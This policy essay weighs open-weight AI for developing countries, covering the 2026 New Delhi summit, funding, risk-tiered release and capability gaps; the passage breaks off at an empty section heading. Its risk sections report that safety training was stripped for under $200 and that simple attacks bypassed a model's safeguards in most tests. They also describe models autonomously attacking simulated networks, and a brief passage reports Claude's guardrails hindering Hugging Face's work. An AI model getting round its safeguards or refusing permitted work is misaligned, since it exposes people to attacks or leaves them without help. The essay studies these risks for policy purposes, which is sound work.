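Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published weights meet both conditions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, so at ten cents a gigabyte, sending a copy to Nairobi costs about $6 and doesn't affect a copy already in Jakarta.

India's government applies the idea to compute and datasets as well as models. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's white paper *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines democratising access as making all three available and affordable to a wide set of users. It would treat them as "digital public goods", according to Digital Watch's *New plan outlines how India will democratise AI infrastructure*. Chandola and Sarma, of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, also want AI to remain a public good,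 with transparent governance.

Compute doesn't fit the definition, because two firms cannot use the same chip at the same time. A government that offers cheap compute has to decide who gets it. Indian officials often compare AI with UPI, the country's public payment system, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends a similar approach to AI. But processing a payment takes almost no computing power, while a large language model needs expensive chips for every answer.

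The owner can also lose much more than the cost of copying. If the Nairobi firm would never have paid for the model, its free copy costs the owner $6 at most. If a London bank downloads the model instead of buying a subscription, the owner loses the subscription revenue as well.

### A say in how AI works

Other supporters of openness care more about control than price. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) gives the example of gig workers and data labellers, who regularly deal with AI systems but have no influence on how AI changes their working conditions.

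In a New Delhi panel discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao described two projects that gave people more influence. More than a thousand researchers from 70 countries worked on BigScience's multilingual model. In New Zealand, the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media consulted its community before building a speech recognition model, obtained consent to use people's data, and designed the model to help revive the Māori language.

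This kind of consent can conflict with open release, because a community that controls its recordings may not want every company to have a model trained on them. People who argue for participation therefore don't always want open weights.

Participation is also hard to organise well. In May 2026 the Maldives held a seven-day public vote on which of 23 proposed government uses of AI to build first. The online vote counted for 30% of the score, alongside an expert jury and a live audience. Shareef, a former Maldivian minister who led work on the country's digital identity system, could find no final voting results or public account of which systems had since gone into service (*South Asia’s smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year*, 2026).

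Governments that ask for a greater say in AI may not want their own critics to have a say in it. China, Cuba, Iran and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration on sharing AI's benefits. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open-weight models to fight authoritarianism.

### Development

Governments mostly talk about growth and public services. Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials of India's state AI programme, want developing countries to turn from "AI takers" into "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. A taker buys a finished product from abroad. The Nairobi firm is a maker in a modest sense, because it adapts a foreign model and keeps the skills and some of the income in Kenya.

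The argument is strongest where foreign companies see too little profit to serve a market. CODI (2026), a coalition that campaigns for more languages online, points out that seven languages dominate online content and that 3.4 billion people risk being left out of AI. Local developers who have a model's weights can adapt it to a neglected language without having to persuade its owner that the market is large enough.

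Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, goes further in Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*, saying it is increasingly clear that only open-source models give developing countries a real chance of benefiting economically. "Only" seems too strong, since a Kenyan firm can earn money from a tool built on a closed API, though it would have less control over its costs and could lose access to the model.

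Danish is more cautious about the benefits, warning that AI could cost jobs without raising productivity and stressing that it will not bring any benefits by itself. A free model does not supply engineers either. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) finds that reusing open models eases shortages of money and capacity, but that access alone does not give people the knowledge to steer a model or replace it. In January 2026, the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, raised concerns about infrastructure, connectivity and skills for AI.

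### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first of the global AI summits to take place in a developing country. India, Egypt and Kenya co-chaired its working group on democratising AI resources, according to Eastern Mirror's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratisation of AI*. More than 30 countries took part, and the group produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI.

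The summit's main text, the New Delhi Declaration, mentions the Charter and several other initiatives. The table follows the wording published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Initiative | Purpose | How the Declaration treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | "Take note"; voluntary and non-binding |
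| Global AI Impact Commons | A platform for copying successful uses of AI in other regions | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice for secure AI | "Recognize the development"; voluntary and non-binding |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between researchers and pooled research capabilities | "Take note"; voluntary |
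| Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Guidance on training people for an AI economy | "Take note"; the principles are voluntary |

None of this is binding. In diplomatic language, governments "take note" of a document to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting it. *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), an interview with the working group's chair, overstates the Charter's status by introducing it as a collective commitment that the Declaration adopted.

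The Declaration's passage on openness is also weaker than the speeches that welcomed it. It says that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread and adapt. But it never mentions model weights, and an open-source application can still depend on a closed model through an API.

The official list of endorsers has grown from 88 to 92. It now includes 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Kenya, Indonesia, the United States and China are on the list. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries have endorsed, and Nigeria and South Africa are not on it.

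The United States supported the Declaration but did not agree with India's wider aims. On the last day of the summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "we totally reject global governance of AI". This did not contradict the Declaration, which creates no global authority over AI and gives no country a right to anyone else's chips or models.

In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading AI companies voluntarily promised to publish analysis of how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. With better tests, the Nairobi firm could find out whether a closed model's Swahili is good enough before it pays for the model. But the companies did not promise open weights, lower prices or free compute. OpenUK expects the usage analysis by the next summit, which Geneva will host in the first half of 2027.

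### What has followed the summit

The working group also proposed MAITRI, a platform to connect governments, researchers and institutions to the resources they need for AI. The group's chair, the Indian official Saurabh Garg, said in May that the real work was only beginning. Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* reports that India had announced at the summit that it would share its AI infrastructure and models with other developing countries.

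Some smaller projects have started. In June, India's language technology programme, Bhashini, signed an agreement with Kathmandu University to work on language AI, according to Indiablooms' *India, Nepal partner on language AI, digital public infrastructure under new MoU* (2026). In October, India, one of ten pilot countries in the ITU's AI for Good Lab, hosted a workshop for the lab. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that participants discussed requirements for a "sandbox" where countries can test AI before using it widely.

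Ten months after the summit, Shareef concludes that it has produced more statements than institutions in South Asia. Bangladesh was still drafting its national AI policy, and Shareef could find no public record of who sits on Pakistan's AI council. These examples mostly show that national governments are slow, which is not the summit's fault. The Charter itself is better judged by one of the tests Shareef proposes for 2027, which is whether a small country can get affordable compute on published terms without depending on a single provider. An agreement to cooperate on Nepali language technology is useful, but it is far from meeting that test.

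### The UN's proposed fund

The UN General Assembly has endorsed help for developing countries several times but provided little money for it. In 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on AI and a China-led resolution on building countries' AI capacity. In August 2025 it adopted Resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a scientific panel and an international dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments compare policies, but neither provides funding.

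In New Delhi, António Guterres requested $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, a sum he described as less than 1% of a single technology company's turnover. According to his 2025 report, the fund would help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, compute, data and models. The $3 billion is a target for voluntary contributions, not part of members' assessed dues. The South Centre still called the fund "proposed" in May 2026.

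The fund is small compared with some of the needs. Danish cites an ITU estimate that getting everyone online by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion, roughly 900 times the size of the fund. The South Centre hopes the fund will also help to pay for data centres, which cost at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt to build in the Asia-Pacific region. At $6 million per megawatt, the fund would pay for 500 megawatts of data centres, excluding the chips. Construction in Africa can cost 10–20% more per megawatt than the global average, and hotter climates raise maintenance costs.

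The $3 billion would go further if the aim is to run existing models. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million, enough to buy 115 sets of the eight H100 chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the cost of buildings, power and staff. No country could train a frontier model with its share, but many could run existing models for hospitals, universities and small firms. It therefore helps to ask how much compute a country actually needs, as the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau did in a summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*.

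### Critics on the same side

Astha Kapoor, of the Indian research group Aapti Institute, warned on the New Delhi panel that openness can turn into a programme of adoption, in which governments measure success by how many people use AI and give less money and attention to health, education and other basic problems. Their countries may also become test sites for foreign models.

The first danger exists even when the model is free. A health ministry that spends $200,000 on chips could instead have employed 40 nurses for a year, assuming an annual salary of $5,000. The chips may still be worth buying if the software saves existing nurses enough time, but the ministry would have to measure the time saved rather than count downloads.

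Open weights change the second danger but do not remove it. A clinic that runs the model itself can keep its patients' data, but the foreign developer may not hear about the model's mistakes, and local doctors may be the first to discover that it handles Swahili badly.

Other critics object to how people use the word "open". Alondra Nelson, who helped lead science and technology policy in the Biden White House, complained on the same panel of "being asked to be content with" weights alone. She said the older open-source movement also wanted to shift power, make technology accountable and give communities shared infrastructure. She thinks politicians often use competition with China as an excuse to leave out those aims. Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN* records a related point made in 2024 by Anita Gurumurthy, an Indian researcher, that openness in AI doesn't necessarily bring transparency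 or democracy.

One remedy is to specify which parts of an AI system must be open. Participants in a workshop described in Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) wanted to treat openness as a set of components, such as models, data and tools, each with its own benefits and risks. A ministry that asks suppliers for "downloadable weights, a licence for commercial use and a description of the training data" is harder to mislead than one that asks for "open source". Such a request would have helped the Indian government, which put money into the project that produced Sarvam's supposedly open-source models.

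India's claim to lead this camp also has critics. The AI Now Institute (2026), a New York research group, links the summit's promise to "give voice to the Global South" to India's pursuit of economic and diplomatic leadership. Bal (2026), in *India’s Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home*, argues that India must first change its data protection law so that local start-ups can use publicly available data. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* criticises the Declaration for falling short on human rights. OpenUK says the chief executives' roundtable included 16 company heads but nobody from civil society.

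### Who pays for a model that is then given away

The public-good argument is a reason to make a finished model free, but it doesn't settle who should pay to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $100 million to train, that 2,000 firms in rich countries would each pay $50,000 for a copy, and that 20,000 firms in poor countries would each pay $2,000.

| Price of a copy | Firms that get one | Income | Developer's result |
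|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2,000 | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $2,000 | 22,000 | $44 million | Loses $56 million |
| Free | 22,000 | 0 | Loses $100 million |

A free model is worth $140 million to its users, more than it cost, but the developer loses everything it spent. With an API, the developer could charge rich customers more than poor ones. That is much harder once the weights are public, because rich customers can download them too.

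Governments could cover the cost, since taxpayers as a whole gain more than they spend. But every government gets the weights whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, offers a partial solution. He argues that a state concerned about AI sovereignty cannot justify paying for a foreign closed system while neglecting domestic and open-source alternatives. Many governments already buy AI, so some of the money could come from existing budgets, though poor countries have small AI budgets to redirect.

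Philanthropies have more money to offer than a year ago. The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026) reports. It also brought together more than 40 organisations, including CODI, behind a five-year goal of helping 3.4 billion people use AI in their own languages. If a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and is out of date within a year, $1 billion would not let a charity keep building leading models for long, but it could pay for many recordings, translations and tests in neglected languages. Donors would still choose which projects to support, which is awkward for people who want those affected by AI to decide.

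Companies that profit from related products, such as Nvidia and Alibaba, pay for most of the strong open-weight models available today. This funding is much larger than charitable funding and needs no new treaty or tax. But a company can quickly change its mind, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark's weights private, and no African government had a say in that decision.

Joint purchasing works better for chips than for models. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposes a framework linking regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual datasets with a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Ten firms that each need eight H100 chips for a tenth of the time can share one $200,000 set for $20,000 each, instead of each buying its own. They would have to agree on whose work runs first and who repairs the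 machines. Gitau calls the effort of working together a "collaboration tax". Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, thinks the effort is worthwhile, and points to an African AI council of 49 countries that aims to avoid duplicating what others have already built.

Public, charitable and pooled money on the scale now proposed could help a lot with datasets, fine-tuning and shared chips, but it could not pay for a regular supply of new frontier models. Developing countries still depend on companies in the United States and China for those models.

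## The case for making openness depend on risk

Most of the arguments so far judge a release by whether it benefits the United States, China, or developers who want a model to build on. Many AI safety researchers would first ask how much harm the release could do. They don't object to publishing a weak model, whoever benefits, but they think nobody should publish a sufficiently dangerous one, whether to win customers in Jakarta or to help them.

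In July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticized Washington and Beijing for spending a week arguing about whose models people should use, when the most important news was that AI models had broken into Hugging Face. Those models were closed, so keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. The case for caution about open weights is the narrower one that publishing them removes most of the ways to correct a mistake.

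### Why a release is hard to correct

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix safeguards or withdraw the model, but Z.ai cannot do any of that for copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

A company that waits to publish a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of the problem. (Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.) The asymmetry favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. But waiting can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient whose illness a clinic could have caught with the new model.

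The safeguards that come with the weights are weak. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train them further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. Most people who want an unguarded model don't even need that skill, because somebody else can publish one. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

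An honest developer can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. If the Nairobi firm trained a model on its clinical notes, the model might start answering questions it used to refuse, and the firm might not notice.

The most durable protection is to remove dangerous biological material from the data before training, because nobody can recover knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. It also looks harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

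### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. It is a more reasonable measure than whether a release could help a criminal, because almost any useful technology helps some criminals, and a rule based on that would ban nearly everything. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that people should judge open models by marginal risk.

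Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals break into 100 hospitals a year. A new open model would let them break into 12 more but would also help hospitals prevent 4 break-ins, so its marginal risk would be 8 break-ins a year. If it helped hospitals prevent 15 instead, publishing it would make them safer.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. Before publishing the model, the company trained it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues find the approach sensible but object that OpenAI judged its own model, by its own standards, against a baseline that keeps changing.

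The moving baseline matters because small increases add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose each of five releases raises hospital break-ins by 8%, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. All five would stay under a 10% limit, but break-ins would rise from 100 a year to 147. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the same baseline year.

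Judging models by their marginal risk also favours whoever publishes second. Once one company has published a dangerous model, its competitors can publish equally dangerous ones and truthfully say they have added very little risk. The most permissive developer can therefore lower the standard for everyone else.

Using closed models as the baseline can also mislead when access to them is restricted. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos 5, so most criminals cannot use it. An open model that only matched its capabilities could still add a great deal of risk by making them available to criminals.

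Testers know more about what open-weight models can do than about how much harm results, and nobody has measured the total harm well. In 2024 NTIA found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build its ability to monitor them and to act. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

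### The Kimi K3 assessment

The best public tests measure hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Moonshot offered the model as a service but had not yet published its weights. They released their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

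One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

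The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Starting with access to the network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

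K3 was well behind, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and no provider would notice the failures if the attacker runs a private copy. Because K3 was measured at one success in only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The result shows that K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. This poses little threat to a large bank, but a small clinic might have such a network.

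The comparison with closed models also understates how useful K3 is to a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

### What later tests found

The testing institutes have since had to build harder networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's next model with the model Anthropic restricts to vetted partners. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on newer closed models. The table adds figures from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

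| Simulated network | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | The two most reliable: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life: small, with stronger security | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro: one success | Mythos 5: came close, no success |
| Zero Energy: the hardest, with no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: no success | Mythos 5: no success; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run |

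The difference between three successes and two is not meaningful, and none of these networks had human defenders. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Anyone can now download a model that is about as good at these attacks as one that the US government barred foreigners from using in June.

### How long defenders have to prepare

K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. That fits the estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July paper from Britain's AISI, that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute tested both kinds of model on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, then looked for older closed models that performed as well as the open ones. GLM-5.2, an open model, was about four months behind on the short tasks and up to seven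 on the networks. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months. The lag seems fairly steady, but the models attackers can download keep improving. If the lag holds, people could download a model that solves Zero Energy by mid-2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models that year.

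The lag between closed and open models helps only defenders who can use the closed model. Suppose a company offers a new closed model in January and an equally capable open one appears in June. A bank given access in January has five months to find and repair flaws in its systems, while one given access in April has two. A bank without access to the closed model can't start until June, when attackers get the open model too.

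Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how attackers can use this delay. Mozilla had published fixes for Firefox but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. A hospital that takes months to install updates would be exposed for much longer.

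So many serious software flaws came to light in October 2026 that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on security teams seems to be a sign that the system is working, because people are finding and repairing flaws. A rise in disclosures cannot by itself show whether open models have helped attackers or defenders more.

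### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose choosing how to release a model according to how safe it has proved to be. Their proposal has roughly four tiers of release, though they don't number them.

| Tier | Who can use the model | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | Most models |
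| Verified access | Approved researchers can download the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never hold the weights | Work that doesn't need a private copy |
| No release | Nobody outside | No available form of release is safe enough |

To judge a model's risk, testers would check what it can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping somebody attack a power grid. Government safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with specialists in biology, chemistry and other fields. The developer would then present a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the release is safe. Governments would turn the standards into policy and enforce them. For now, each developer decides how openly to release its models.

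Setting the thresholds is the hard part, and the proposal leaves that to the institutes. Tse and colleagues suggest comparing a model's risk with society's ability to withstand the harm. The risk depends on how dangerous the model could become in skilled hands, who could get it and where they might use it. Developers can immediately release a model in the green zone openly, but they must stage or restrict the release of one in the yellow zone and should hold back one in the red zone.

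Under verified access, a single leaked copy is enough to make the model public. If 200 researchers download the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Özcan and colleagues compare verified access with controlled medical databases such as UK Biobank, which also check their users. A sandbox carries less risk of a leak, but a researcher in Nairobi would again depend on somebody else's servers.

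Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

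The safeguards still did not hold up well once the weights were out. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also says, more generally, that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however strong. A two-week delay gives partners time to prepare, but does little to control how people use the model afterwards.

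### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it never offered to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI describes the project as an initiative of more than $100 million.

Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but this figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many were repaired. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 also had a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. Project Glasswing therefore gave its members about as much time as the British estimate suggests.

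Members' nationality matters a great deal to outside developers. Access to Mythos Preview was not purely American, since Britain's AISI had it early enough to publish its tests in April. But the clearest evidence on defenders concerns its successor, Mythos 5. The US government let American organisations resume using that model while Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

The programme did help countries outside it. If a member repairs a flaw in a widely used browser, a clinic in Nairobi benefits as soon as it installs the update. But large American companies are unlikely to look for flaws in software that only Kenyans use, such as a county hospital's records system, and the people who maintain that software cannot use Mythos to do so themselves.

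### Bills that would require approval before release

Some members of Congress want the government to decide whether developers can release AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government block dangerous models. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

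Approval of open weights can work fully only if it comes before release, because an order to withdraw published weights would remove only the official copies. A regulator that knows this may refuse more open releases than closed ones, even when the models are equally capable.

An American approval rule would not bind Moonshot, although Beijing's proposed licence thresholds might. A national rule reduces the world's risk only if the country's developers have models more dangerous than those others already publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a "shared international interest", which is a good reason to want common rules, but the United States and China have not agreed on any.

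### Testing by people outside the leading powers

Critics of restriction reply that open weights are a safety measure, because outsiders can test a model without its developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October that found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan would need Anthropic's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to test Mythos 5 in the same way.

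Outside researchers can also adapt safeguards to languages that the developer neglected. A company in Beijing or California may never check whether its model refuses a dangerous request in Swahili. Kenyan researchers could find a failure like this through an API, but they need the weights to retrain the model. Their corrected version would protect honest users, such as patients who ask a clinic's chatbot about medicines, but it would not stop a criminal from using the original.

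Verified access could preserve much of this work if Kenyan and Indonesian institutions qualified for it. The debate would then be over who counts as a trusted researcher and how to treat firms that want to build products and are not researchers.

### Safety for countries without the strongest models

A country shut out of the strongest defensive tools is less safe than one that has them. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when Claude's guardrails hindered its work, and a security team in Jakarta might have no other option. Open-weight models are capable enough to be useful. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A defender can use the same ability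 to test a network before a criminal attacks it. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release, accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

This is a good argument for giving the country defensive tools but a weaker one for publishing them. Indonesia would be better off if its banks had Mythos 5 and criminals had nothing similar. But Anthropic and Washington decide whether Indonesian banks get Mythos 5, and they can change their minds. A government that cannot count on that access may reasonably prefer open weights, even though its attackers would have them too.

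Tse and colleagues say the same model can be acceptable in a society that is ready for it and unacceptable in one that is not. But a developer cannot publish weights only to well-prepared countries. If a release enables attacks that American hospitals could withstand, Kenyan hospitals are exposed to them the same day, and they may have far fewer people to defend them. This could be a reason to set a stricter threshold or to pay for better Kenyan defences. Either way, Kenyans should have a say in the choice.

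### Who writes the rules

Many people outside the leading powers suspect that a risk-based rule would protect the leaders' position. If the rule let developers publish a model only after closed models had moved well ahead of it, countries that rely on open weights would always be behind, however safe the models were. Tse and colleagues come fairly close to this by requiring stricter testing the nearer a model is to the closed frontier, although they require more checks rather than a delay. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as taking over a defended network, would be harder to use as a trade barrier.

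Özcan and colleagues admit that under a sound policy, some models might eventually be judged too dangerous to release openly in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this may still be the safest course, especially if governments and experts from many countries agree on it. That agreement is important because American developers of closed models obviously benefit if their open competitors are considered dangerous. The Kenyan government has more reason to trust a threshold that its own officials helped to set and that applies equally to American and Chinese models.

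However, the suspicion doesn't refute the evidence. A Brussels think tank proposed the tiers, and Z.ai, which is known for publishing weights, helped write a framework that includes a red zone. British, American and Japanese government institutes have reported that Chinese open models are getting better at hacking.

For most outside developers, a well-designed threshold would change little at first. A firm that drafts Indonesian contracts or writes up Swahili consultations does not need a model that can break into a company network, and many weaker models would remain open. But general models have been getting better at both ordinary work and hacking. If that continues, a fixed threshold could eventually cover the models those firms most want to use.

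## What outside developers can build with open weights

The firms in Nairobi and Jakarta need a model that writes accurate Swahili or Indonesian at a price they can afford, even if it isn't the most capable one. Whether open weights meet that need depends on how good the free models are, what they cost to run, and how much work it takes to adapt them to a local language. Several governments have paid for such adaptations, so there are now results to judge.

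### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were 3 months and about 7 points behind the best closed ones on average. The average gap since January 2026 has been slightly wider, at 4 months and 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's newer figures are from May and predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

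An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

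The choice of test matters even more. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on mostly private benchmarks, and that public ones understate the gap by almost half. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, while GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

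The table also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average in October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
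| CAISI's general tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Furniture assembly | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Kimi K3 did better on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40% less. People's preferences are a looser measure than a test with right answers, but they reflect what customers notice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

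A firm that drafts contracts can tolerate a lag of four to ten months if last year's closed models were good enough for the job. A firm with very little hardware has to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. None of these figures is specific to Swahili or Indonesian, and the lag could be quite different in those languages.

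### The memory a model needs

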